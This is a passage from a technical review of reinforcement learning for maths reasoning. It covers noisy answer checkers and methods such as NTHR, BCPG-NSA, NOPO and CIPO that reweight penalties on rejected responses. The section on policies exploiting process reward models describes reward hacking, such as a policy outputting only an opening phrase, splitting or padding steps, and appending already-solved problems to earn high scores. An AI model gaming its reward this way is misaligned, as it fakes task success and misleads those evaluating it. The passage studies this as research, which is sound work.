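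Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate. Dividing by J can do nothing more if J is the same for every question. If developers knew the error rate for each type of question, they could also use the correction to give more weight to types that the checker often misreads, but no weight helps where J is 0.

In the same work, Gupta and Joshi also report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 with uncorrected noisy rewards. This is another sign that the mild effects seen with Qwen models may not carry over to other models.

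Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Wrong reference answers that repeat the model's own mistakes, like those in Zhu and Kang's experiment, violate this assumption. Suppose half the questions have such references, and on those the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.4. On the other half, J is 1. If the questions are equally difficult, the average is 0.3, and a correction based on that average more than triples the signal on every question, including those where it favors wrong answers over correct ones.

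The error rate also has to be estimated. Cai and colleagues propose an appeals mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks answers that the rules rejected to estimate the false-negative rate during training. But once a second checker has identified a misread answer, the training program could change that response's reward to 1, as TinyV does, removing the penalty. Estimating the rate from a sample takes less computation than reviewing every rejection, but misread responses outside the sample still count as failures.

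## NTHR: a smaller penalty on tokens shared with correct responses

Corrections based on an average error rate treat all rejected responses to a question alike. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead reduce the penalty on the tokens in rejected responses that most resemble tokens in accepted ones.

One example in the paper is a correct answer in the wrong format. The task was to find the greatest integer n such that n² − 11n + 24 ≤ 0. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters factored the expression into (n − 3)(n − 8), tested a number in each of the three intervals and concluded that n lies between 3 and 8. It ended with "In boxed format, the answer is 8" but didn't write the `\boxed{}` command, so the response got a reward of 0. The update then penalised all of this reasoning. It was also supposed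 to make the accepted responses to the same question more likely, but it barely did.

### One question, one update

To measure this effect, Deng and colleagues took one question at a time. They sampled eight responses and kept the question only if the checker accepted some and rejected others. They then made a single GRPO update on that question, recorded how much the log-probability of each accepted response had changed, and restored the original parameters before the next question. The result for a question is the average change:

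Δ = average over accepted responses of [ln π_new(response) − ln π_old(response)]

Here π is the probability the policy gives to the whole response. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems, Δ was negative for a sizeable share of the questions, meaning the update made correct responses to those questions less likely. With two Qwen models on MATH questions, Δ was often only slightly positive.

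Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement, meaning that training lowers the probability of a correct response or raises it by less than some small amount. The name comes from research on Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred response and sometimes makes the preferred one less likely too. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the proposed explanations. In several of them, the cause is pairs whose two responses are very similar.

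To check that the penalties were responsible, the researchers repeated the test with every negative advantage set to 0. On the questions where gains had been smallest, many accepted responses then gained several times as much. But on some questions the Qwen maths model's accepted responses gained less without the penalties, so some penalties help.

Deng and colleagues also read the rejected responses to the questions with the smallest gains, and their conference poster describes most of these cases as "Almost Correct" or "Format Issue". The DeepSeek model's most extreme case was a puzzle about a push-button lock. The response reached the correct answer, 770, several times but repeatedly expressed doubt about it and hit the length limit. The Qwen maths model's most extreme case asked how many times the graph of a function crosses two of its mirror images. The response missed the point at x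 = 0, where f(x) and f(−x) always meet, and gave 20 instead of 21. A missing box, a cut-off response and a real error near the end can therefore all limit the accepted responses' gains.

Displacement may do more damage over a long run. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a model that answers questions using a search engine. Shortly before training collapsed, accepted responses became less likely on more than half of the questions. By then, about 60% of the rejected responses began with a search that found the same documents as an accepted response, so the penalty fell on a good first step. Adding a loss term that resists these drops in probability prevented the collapse, and the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 33.6 to 44.1. This doesn't prove that displacement caused the collapse, because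 a term that limits how far probabilities can fall might steady an unstable run whatever the cause.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) gives a reason not to attribute too much to displacement. It compared hard questions that a policy eventually learns with ones it never learns. At the start of training, correct and incorrect responses pulled the parameters in very similar directions on both kinds of question. This kind of interference therefore seems common early on, and policies often overcome it.

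### How a penalty spreads

At each position in a response, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. All positions in all responses use the same matrix, so changing it to make a token less likely at one position also changes the probabilities at other positions, especially those with similar hidden vectors.

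Deng and colleagues work out how much a penalty on one token of a rejected response changes the log-probability of one token of an accepted response. The part of the effect that they focus on is proportional to

−w · α · ⟨h, h′⟩

Here w is the size of GRPO's penalty, √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that the checker accepts. The last factor is the inner product of the two hidden vectors, which is large when the contexts are similar. The factor α compares the two prediction errors. A prediction error is a list with one entry per vocabulary token. The entry for the token in the response is 1 minus its probability, and the entry for every other token is the negative of its probability.

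Suppose the policy has only two plausible next words, "odd" with probability 0.6 and "even" with probability 0.4. An accepted response continues with "odd", so its prediction error is (0.4, −0.4). If a rejected response also writes "odd" in a similar context, its error is the same and α is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the penalty makes "odd" less likely in the accepted response as well. If the rejected response writes "even" instead, its error is (−0.6, 0.6) and α is −0.48, so the penalty makes "odd" more likely in the accepted response.

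A shared token does little harm when the policy is almost certain of it. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a response that correctly computes 5 · 4 = 20 and then writes 20 + 3 = 24. GRPO penalises the correct "20" along with the wrong sum. But if the policy gives "20" a probability of 0.95 each time, α is at most 0.005, and the penalty hardly spreads. The harm comes mainly from shared tokens the policy was unsure of. This fits a finding in *Token Hidden Reward*, the follow-up paper by Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), that the most influential tokens overlapped by about 90% with those where the policy was least certain.

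Accepted responses influence one another in the same way, but with the opposite sign. Adding up these influences gives a score for the whole question, and Deng and colleagues tested whether it predicts displacement. For the DeepSeek model, the ten questions with the worst scores included five of the ten with the smallest gains. For the Qwen maths model, they included six. Ten questions picked at random would include about two.

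This test is more convincing than the derivation, which leaves out part of the update and assumes that no two responses start with the same token. But both responses in the paper's main example start with "To determine". Responses with identical openings have identical hidden vectors over those tokens, and the formula omits the extra interaction this causes.

### Scoring the tokens of a rejected response

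That example asks how many numbers are both primes below 30 and positive odd numbers. There are ten primes below 30, and all except 2 are odd, so the answer is 9. Most of the text in one rejected response is correct. The response listed the ten primes but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8.

NTHR is named after the "negative token hidden reward" it computes. It first collects the hidden vector and prediction error for every token in the group. GRPO already runs the responses through the old policy to get their probabilities, so this requires no extra pass.

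It then scores each token of a rejected response by adding up α · ⟨h, h′⟩ over every token of every accepted response. A high score means penalising the token would make the accepted responses less likely. In the response about primes, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high. In the inequality example, the main steps and the correct answer, 8, also scored high. In the question about graphs, the mistaken step scored low.

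NTHR sets a threshold by computing the same kind of score for the tokens of the accepted responses, averaging it within each response and taking the lowest average. It then selects the tokens in rejected responses that score above this threshold.

Finally, NTHR multiplies the advantage of each selected token by

η = 2 · |0.5 − p|

If the checker accepts four of the eight responses, η is 0. The selected tokens, such as "odd", then get no penalty, while the others keep an advantage of −1. If it accepts six, η is 0.5 and the selected tokens get half of the usual −1.73. Deng and colleagues keep more of the penalty on hard questions, because a few correct responses may not be enough to select the right tokens, and on easy questions, to avoid rewarding them too much. The calculation took 22 seconds of a 522-second training step for the Qwen maths model.

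In the single-update test, with η fixed at 0, the likelihood of the accepted responses rose more under NTHR than under GRPO on every question. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only a little. The score therefore identifies the tokens that cause displacement, but this test doesn't show that the policy becomes better at maths.

### One more AIME problem

Deng and colleagues trained several Qwen models on the harder MATH questions, and one of them also on DeepScaleR. The table shows the average score on five maths benchmarks. The last column was added for this report and gives the published percentages as numbers of problems, based on the usual sizes of the benchmarks (1,517 problems in total).

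| Model | Untrained | GRPO | NTHR | Problems solved, NTHR minus GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on DeepScaleR | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 | −19 |

NTHR has the higher average in every row, but the average gives each benchmark the same weight, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Each AIME problem solved adds 3.3 points to that benchmark's score and 0.67 points to the average, so a single extra problem accounts for most of the 0.80-point gain of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The 3-billion-parameter model solved one more AIME problem and five more AMC problems, which added 3.2 points to its average. It also solved about 21 fewer problems on OlympiadBench, which lowered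 its average by only 0.6 points.

Over all five rows, the models trained with NTHR solved four fewer problems than those trained with GRPO. Counting problems gives most of the weight to two large benchmarks, so it isn't a better measure in itself. But a general improvement should show up on both measures, and NTHR's improvement shows up on only one.

Deng and colleagues also tested the models with a single attempt at each problem, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In their follow-up, *Token Hidden Reward*, which method scored higher depended on the decoding. The paper extends the score to accepted responses, and one version of its method strengthens the updates that make accepted responses more likely and weakens those that make them less likely. On two years of AIME and one set of AMC problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.2 with this version under greedy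 decoding, compared with 28.6 with GRPO. But averaged over 256 sampled responses per problem, its accuracy was 26.6, compared with 28.6 for GRPO. The smaller maths model also did better than GRPO under greedy decoding and worse when sampled. If the method had made the policy more confident in correct answers, sampling should have shown a gain too.

Ordinary tuning might also explain gains of this size. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared GRPO with another method over 24 random seeds, and changing the learning rate alone brought GRPO within half a point of that method. Deng and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for GRPO and NTHR, but NTHR makes some updates smaller, and GRPO might have benefited from smaller updates too.

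### Why some penalties have to stay

Dropping all penalties on rejected responses would keep a misread response from affecting training, but when Deng and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average fell to 39.84, compared with 41.14 for GRPO. The model solved about 25 fewer problems in total, 21 of them on OlympiadBench, so the loss doesn't depend on a few AIME problems.

The researchers also tried multiplying the penalty by η for every token in rejected responses, not just the selected ones. This scored 40.00, below GRPO, which they take as evidence that the selection matters. But the whole shortfall comes from three AMC problems, so the evidence is weak.

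We can expect penalties to help because penalizing a wrong response frees up probability for the alternatives. A reward makes the sampled response more likely and everything else less likely, including correct approaches that the policy hasn't tried yet. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied rewards and penalties separately, and later work cites them for the finding that penalties can improve reasoning and keep responses varied. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which retells the NTHR work, also concludes that training should keep penalties but weight them token by token.

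*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its method, NOPO, is designed for checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. For instance, a program that fails a test has a bug, but it can pass a couple of tests and still be wrong. On TACO, a set of programming problems, every program by Qwen3-4B that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were about 65% of those that passed.

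NOPO therefore penalises rejected responses but doesn't reward accepted ones. The penalty on a response shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under the original model, which stops the policy from lowering its probability indefinitely. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of responses in the group that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects the whole group, the penalty is 0, because there is no sign that the policy has a better response to move towards.

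The results depend on how many attempts the policy gets. This table shows the percentage of CodeContests programming problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once:

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO made the policy much more reliable on problems it could already solve, while NOPO widened the range of problems it could solve. The policies were trained on the same problems they were evaluated on, although training used only the public tests. On three other programming benchmarks, the NOPO policy still solved an average of 29.5% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% for the GRPO policy.

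Answer checkers for maths have the opposite weakness, so NOPO would learn only from their rejections, which are their unreliable verdicts. Suppose all eight responses are correct, but the checker misreads one and rejects it. NOPO would ignore the seven accepted responses and penalise the rejected one at seven eighths of full strength, so the whole update would be a mistake.

The counterpart of NOPO for answer checkers would be to learn only from accepted responses, the variant that scored 39.84. Deng and colleagues tested it on MATH, where good rule-based checkers wrongly reject only about 5% of correct answers, so most of the penalties it dropped were probably deserved. Dropping the penalties might do more good than harm on data like TinyV's, where more than a third of the rejections were misreadings.

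### What NTHR does for a misread response

NTHR suits answer checkers better than NOPO because it uses the accepted responses, which are nearly always correct, to determine which tokens in a rejected response to penalize less. This doesn't require knowing why the checker rejected the response. But how much it reduces the penalty on a misread response depends on the other responses in the group.

NTHR needs at least one accepted response to compare the tokens with, so it can't be used with methods such as *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which sample only one response per question. Even one accepted response may provide little protection, because the threshold then depends only on how strongly that response's tokens influence one another, including each token's influence on itself. This probably makes the threshold too high for most tokens in the rejected responses to pass.

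When NTHR does select a token, it shrinks the penalty but can't turn it into a reward, because η is never negative. This table shows the advantage of a selected token in a misread response, in a group of eight:

| Accepted responses | GRPO | NTHR | NTHR with η = 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.43 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
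| 6 | −1.73 | −0.87 | −0.43 |
| 7 | −2.65 | −1.98 | −0.33 |

A perfect checker would give all of these tokens a positive advantage, or 0 in the last row if all eight responses are correct. NTHR comes closest to this when the checker accepts half of the group. It helps much less on questions the policy has mastered, where the penalty is largest. Deng and colleagues also trained with DAPO's filter, which keeps such misread groups in the batch.

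The last column shows another version, in which the penalty on a selected token never exceeds 0.5. It scored 42.66 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 41.94 for the default, and 34.68 with the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 36.30. These differences are too small to settle which version is better in general. The capped version looks safer with a checker that often misreads answers, but it also reduces the penalty on responses that really are wrong when the model has mastered the question.

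The remaining tokens get the full penalty. NTHR chooses which tokens to penalize less by their resemblance to accepted responses, not by their correctness. In the earlier triangle question, if a misread response reasons like the accepted ones, NTHR should remove much of the penalty on its reasoning and probably none of the penalty on the unfamiliar "7.5" at the end. But when the reasoning is that similar, the accepted responses already offset most of the harm.

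If the misread response instead used an unusual method, such as placing the triangle on a coordinate grid, its distinctive steps have little in common with the accepted responses. Those steps are likely to score low and keep the full penalty, even though this response needs protection most.

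## BCPG-NSA: labelling correct steps inside rejected responses

NTHR keeps the full penalty on steps that resemble nothing in an accepted response, even if those steps are correct. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) check correctness more directly by having two models label the steps of every rejected response before training. Their method, BCPG-NSA (Behavior Constrained Policy Gradient with Negative Sample Augmentation), then reduces the penalty on steps that both models label correct, and can turn it into a reward.

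### Fine-tuning on 19,000 rejected responses

Researchers at the Chinese company StepFun first tested whether rejected responses contain anything worth learning. From an open dataset of DeepSeek-R1's responses, they built two training sets with the same questions, one of 19,000 responses with correct final answers and one of 19,000 with wrong ones. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set, training it to reproduce the text without rewards or penalties.

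| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| Fine-tuned on accepted responses | 52.75 | 39.42 |
| Fine-tuned on rejected responses | 41.67 | 34.00 |

The rejected responses produced roughly three quarters of the gain. (The paper says that fine-tuning started from the base model, so the instruct model isn't quite the right baseline, but that hardly matters with gains this large.)

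It is less clear what the model learned. The researchers credit the useful steps in the rejected responses, but fine-tuning on R1's responses also teaches a model to write at length, check its work often and change approach frequently, as R1 does. These habits may help even if the answers in the training responses are wrong.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found strong evidence for this. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 long solutions. Its average on four maths benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 66.3 with correct solutions and to 63.1 with wrong ones. They then replaced 70% of the digits in the correct solutions with random ones, which produces statements like 1 + 1 = 3. The model still reached 62.0, more than half of the full gain. When they shuffled the reasoning steps instead, it scored 56.1, no better than before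 training.

Style can't explain everything, though. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues generated solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. A small Gemma model fine-tuned on them solved 8% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 12% before training. Training on ordinary solutions with wrong answers raised the score to 19%, and training on solutions with correct answers raised it to 23%. False lemmas did much more harm than random digits, perhaps because they obscure the method of a solution, which random digits leave visible.

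Some of the 19,000 "wrong" responses may also have been correct, and Yang and colleagues don't separate these out. Using the same questions for both sets favours questions whose answers are hard to check, since these often get mixed verdicts. Li and colleagues required an exact match, which makes misreadings even more likely.

The Countdown puzzle largely avoids this problem. The model has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, so a program can check the answer just by evaluating the expression. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned three small models that scored 0% on it without worked examples. The models reached 16% to 21% after training on wrong solutions and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones. Training on wrong solutions therefore helped, but it gave only about half the gain, and some of that may just come from learning the format of the task.

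*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a higher score on AIME 2025 with 1,000 unfiltered solutions (50.0) than with 421 correct ones (43.3). But the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and the scores differ by two problems.

All these models learned from text written by another model, usually a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses, so it already has their style. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on its own accepted responses, its AIME 2024 score fell from 70.58 to 62.92. The fine-tuning test therefore provides little evidence about how much a policy can learn from its own failures.

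### How the two judges label a step

For the main experiment, the researchers used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They sampled 32 responses to each question, scored them with Math-Verify, and dropped questions on which it accepted all 32 or none. This left 2,069 questions and 66,208 responses, of which Math-Verify rejected 14,896. They then trained the model for eight passes over these stored responses, whereas GRPO normally samples new ones as the policy changes.

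A segmentation model first splits each rejected response into steps by meaning, without changing the wording. Two models then label each step as correct or incorrect. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives the question, the steps and the reference answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained to score single steps, gives each one a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.6 counts as correct.

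Long reasoning often goes wrong and recovers, so the instructions to Claude include two rules for labelling steps that follow an error. A step that builds on the error counts as incorrect, even if it adds no new one. A step that fixes the error or starts a sound new approach counts as correct, so that one early error doesn't cause every later step to be labelled incorrect.

BCPG-NSA labels a step correct only if both judges do. It needs no further sampling from the policy, unlike methods that estimate a step's value from the outcomes of many continuations.

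The judges label only rejected responses, so a bad step in an accepted response still gets the full reward. Chandra and colleagues read 20 solutions with correct answers and found fundamental flaws in six. They also read 20 solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in 13.

### A rejected response at four values of β

For each response, BCPG-NSA subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's own reward. Like Dr. GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The result is the weight of each token, except in correct steps of rejected responses, where the method multiplies it by a coefficient β:

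weight = β × (0 − mean reward)

β can be anything from −1 to 1. At 1, the labels have no effect, and the researchers call this version BCPG. Between 0 and 1, correct steps get a smaller penalty. Below 0, they get a reward. The objective also divides each response's total by its length and includes a term that discourages the policy from moving far from where it started.

In one example from the paper, the task is to find the sum of the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. There are 14 of them, from 105 to 196, and the sum is 2,107. The response found the 14 terms but then added 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, which led to 2,093. It checked this result by adding the terms one by one and got 2,107. Then it went back to the formula, repeated the mistake and answered 2,093.

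Suppose Math-Verify accepts 24 of the 32 responses to this question, which is close to the average in the dataset, and both judges agree on the labels. The mean reward is 0.75, so the weights are:

| Part of the response | Label | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1: finds the 14 terms | correct | −0.75 | −0.375 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Steps 2–3: adds wrongly, gets 2,093 | incorrect | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
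| Steps 4–5: adds term by term, gets 2,107 | correct | −0.75 | −0.375 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Steps 6–15: returns to 2,093 | incorrect | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

When β is 0 or less, training makes the return to the wrong sum less likely without penalising the check that found the correct sum. This matters because policies often reach a correct answer and then replace it with a wrong one. Alibaba (2026) saw this repeatedly when reproducing DAPO and called it an "Oops Moment".

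However, a negative β can reward correct steps in failed responses too much. The accepted responses in this group have a weight of only +0.25, so at β = −0.5 a correct step in a failed response gets a larger reward than the same step in a successful response of equal length. At this β, that happens whenever the checker accepts more than two thirds of the group.

### About one point on average

The main results use β = 0.5, so they come from halving the penalty on correct steps and never from rewarding them.

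| Benchmark | Before training | Offline GRPO | BCPG (β = 1) | BCPG-NSA (β = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 70.58 | 70.50 | 70.50 | 72.17 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.58 | 50.90 | 52.00 | 54.42 |
| MATH500 | 91.80 | 92.08 | 93.98 | 93.36 |
| LiveCodeBench | 52.40 | 52.97 | 53.26 | 53.84 |
| Average | 66.09 | 66.61 | 67.44 | 68.45 |

The labels add 1.0 points to the average. They help most on AIME and slightly lower the MATH500 score. Each AIME score is an average over 40 attempts, but random sampling still gives it a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The AIME gains of 1.7 and 2.4 points are therefore not much larger than the sampling noise, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

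Yang and colleagues also varied β across the whole range. As β fell from 1, the AIME average rose and then declined, but it was still above BCPG's at β = −0.5.

They then sampled new responses to 1,000 harder problems and trained both versions again. BCPG's AIME average rose by 1.2 points and BCPG-NSA's by 0.6, which narrowed the gap between them from 2.0 points to 1.5. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the gap would keep narrowing.

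### Does the gain depend on the labels?

The researchers also trained with the labels of each judge alone:

| Labels | Tokens labelled correct, out of 118 million | AIME average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (β = 1) | – | 61.25 |
| Process reward model | 38 million | 63.08 |
| Claude | 65 million | 62.75 |
| Both must agree | 26 million | 63.30 |

The three sets of labels worked about equally well, which the paper presents as robustness. But the two judges agreed on only 57% of the tokens, even though the researchers chose the 0.6 threshold to maximize agreement. Both judges labelled the same 26 million tokens correct, and the counts imply that they both labelled another 41 million incorrect. Two judges that assigned the same numbers of labels at random would agree on 48%.

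If such different labels give nearly the same gain, their accuracy may not matter much. Any set of labels with β = 0.5 also lowers the total penalty on rejected responses, by about 11% when both judges must agree and 28% with Claude alone. Training might benefit from that reduction regardless of which steps receive it. Halving the penalty on randomly chosen steps would test this, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

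### Sparing an unusual solution

BCPG-NSA's training data probably contains many misread answers, which the method wasn't designed to handle. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Math-Verify accepted 95% of correct answers on ORZ-Math, which comes from the same project as most of the training questions. At that rate, about 2,700 of the 14,896 rejected responses, or 18%, would have correct answers. Some of the method's gain may therefore come from undoing the checker's mistakes.

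The labels can help here because they don't depend on the checker's verdict. Claude's instructions are to label every step, not to locate an error, and they don't include the fact that the response failed. In the earlier triangle question, Claude can see that 7.5 equals the reference answer 15/2 and label the whole response correct. This also works for the unusual coordinate-grid solution that NTHR would probably still penalise.

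The benefit depends on β. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and the checker misreads one of them, so the mean reward is 0.375. If both judges label every step of the misread response correct, its tokens get an advantage of −0.375 at β = 1, −0.19 at 0.5, 0 at 0 and +0.19 at −0.5. A perfect checker would give them +0.5. The β used in the main experiment therefore still makes a misread response less likely, and only a negative β makes it more likely.

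A negative β would also reward correct steps in responses that really are wrong. If Claude can recognise that the final answer matches the reference, it would be simpler to change the reward to 1, as TinyV does. The researchers could also roughly estimate Math-Verify's false negatives, without any extra labelling, by counting the rejected responses in which every step is labelled correct.

BCPG-NSA can't correct for some misread responses. If the checker rejects all 32 responses to a question, BCPG-NSA drops the question before the responses reach the judges. Keeping it wouldn't help, because every weight would be 0 whatever the value of β. The labels also depend on the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, Claude may look for a mistake in a correct solution to explain the difference.

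### Labelling costs and errors

Claude read about 118 million tokens of rejected responses and wrote a reason for each label. Training took another 14 hours on 64 GPUs. This was practical because the researchers labelled the responses once and reused them. With ordinary GRPO, the judges would have to label new responses at every training step. Gupta and Joshi also note that a fixed process reward model becomes less accurate as training changes the policy's responses, so the existing judges may not suit later responses.

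Correct reasoning can also get low scores. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tested the same process reward model on three datasets. Its scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions to the harder questions from DAPO scored low. Requiring both judges to agree helps avoid rewarding bad steps, but it is a disadvantage for misread responses, because a good step gets the full penalty if either judge mistakenly labels it incorrect. Using Claude's labels alone would probably spare more of the good steps in these responses from that penalty.

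### Policies that exploit process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen policy directly on step scores from BCPG-NSA's process reward model, without an answer checker. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This response scored well because the process reward model checks for errors, and a response without any mathematics contains none.

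Other process reward models have different weaknesses. In the same study, the reward from one called Skywork rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rewording the responses without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one policy learned to put an entire solution into a single long step. Policies in *ScalePRM* (2025) appended unrelated problems that they had already solved.

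Larger policies may be less prone to this. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the checker's verdict with the process reward model's score, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 31.16 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 71.11 with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 92.00, compared with 92.33 with GRPO. Strict formatting rules can also help. *ScalePRM* required exactly one boxed answer with nothing after it, and with this rule its best process-based reward gave better results than rewards based on the reference answers.

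BCPG-NSA is less exposed because the answer checker still determines which responses succeed. When β is 0 or above, the labels can only reduce a penalty, so a failed response is never rewarded for empty but correct sentences. When β is negative, it can be, and a policy could learn to pad its failed responses with such sentences. Training on stored responses limits this, since the policy's new outputs aren't labelled until the next round of sampling. The riskiest combination would be a negative β with new responses and labels at every step.

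VeriGate takes a cautious approach that covers a gap in BCPG-NSA. It uses GRPO whenever the checker accepts at least one response, and turns to the process reward model only when the checker rejects the whole group. That includes groups in which the checker misread every correct answer. Compared with GRPO, the average over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one. (The paper's figures of 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains.)

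VeriGate values each step by adding its score to those of all later steps, which favours early steps regardless of their quality. If every response has four steps that each score 1, the totals are 4, 3, 2 and 1. After normalisation, the first step gets an advantage of +1.34 and the last, which contains the answer, gets −1.34, even though both had the same score.

### CIPO: failed responses as correction exercises

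Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, avoid step labels. Their method, CIPO (Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization), runs ordinary GRPO and adds a second set of exercises. In each exercise, the policy gets a question and one of its own earlier responses, marked "correctness unknown", and has to solve the question. It writes eight new responses, the usual checker scores them, and GRPO compares them with one another. A response with a small slip is easier to repair than a badly wrong one, so more of the new attempts succeed.

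At first, most of the earlier responses in the exercises are failures, but some are successes so that the policy doesn't learn to change every response it is given. CIPO adjusts the mixture during training and prioritizes questions on which the checker accepted three to six of the eight original responses.

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps. Its average on six maths benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 64.4, compared with 61.1 for the best GRPO run that sampled the same number of responses. The trained model solved 85.6% of competition problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 79.4% for the best GRPO run. These gains are larger than BCPG-NSA's, though the starting model was also much weaker.

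CIPO subtracts 1 from the reward when the earlier response was accepted and the new one isn't. Without this penalty, the average was 57.4, below GRPO's, so the extra exercises don't help by themselves. Ren and colleagues conclude that the penalty stops the policy from spoiling correct solutions, but their formulas don't support this. All eight new responses in an exercise share the same earlier response, so the penalty changes rewards of 1 and 0 into 1 and −1, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. The penalty can still matter indirectly, because CIPO uses the same rewards to decide how many successes to include. The seven-point loss without the penalty may come from that mixture or from variation between runs.

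CIPO's GRPO part penalises a misread response as usual. CIPO then prompts the policy to improve on a solution that was already right. Suppose the earlier response solved the triangle question on a coordinate grid and ended in 7.5. Of the eight new responses, three repeat the reasoning but write 15/2, and five keep 7.5. The checker accepts the three, giving each an advantage of +1.29, and rejects the five, giving each −0.77. The policy learns to write the fraction, and the grid method also gets some credit because the accepted responses contain it.

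This could partly offset the original penalty, but the policy earns the credit with the earlier solution in its prompt. Copying a method from the prompt is much easier than producing it without one, and Ren and colleagues don't test whether the method becomes more likely when the prompt contains only the question. If all eight new responses keep 7.5, the exercise has no effect. It also has no effect when the checker can't parse any form of the answer, which leaves only the penalty from ordinary GRPO.

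## Restarting from intermediate steps

CIPO has the policy rewrite a whole failed response. Other methods keep the first few steps, delete the rest and let the policy finish the solution several times. The share of these continuations that the checker accepts shows how promising the solution was at that point. The training program can estimate what a step contributed by comparing the shares before and after it, without a process reward model or an outside judge.

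### The value of a point and the credit of a step

The value of a point in a response is the probability that the policy, continuing from there, ends with an accepted answer. If the program samples ten continuations after the second step and the checker accepts six, the estimated value is 0.6. A step's credit is the change in value across it:

credit = value after the step − value before the step

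After the last step there is nothing left to write, so the value there is simply the reward. Adding up the credits of all the steps cancels every intermediate value and leaves

sum of credits = reward − starting value

where the starting value is the policy's acceptance rate on the question. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, call this sum a credit budget and describe GRPO as spreading it uniformly over the response. (Strictly, GRPO gives every token the whole difference, not a share of it.)

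Credit in this sense measures how much a step helps this particular policy, not whether the step is correct. A correct but unnecessary remark gets about 0. A correct first step towards a method that the policy can't carry out gets negative credit, although a judge looking for errors would approve of it. A wrong step that the policy nearly always notices and repairs gets credit only slightly below 0.

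Zhang treats the checker and the policy that writes the continuations as part of the definition of credit, so changing either one changes the quantity being measured. With a faulty checker, the value is the chance of an accepted answer, which may differ from the chance of a correct one. Zhang also warns that restarting a model from saved text doesn't restore its exact internal state, which can add noise to the credit of single tokens. Repeating the same restart several times shows how large that noise is.

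### VinePPO: nine continuations from each step

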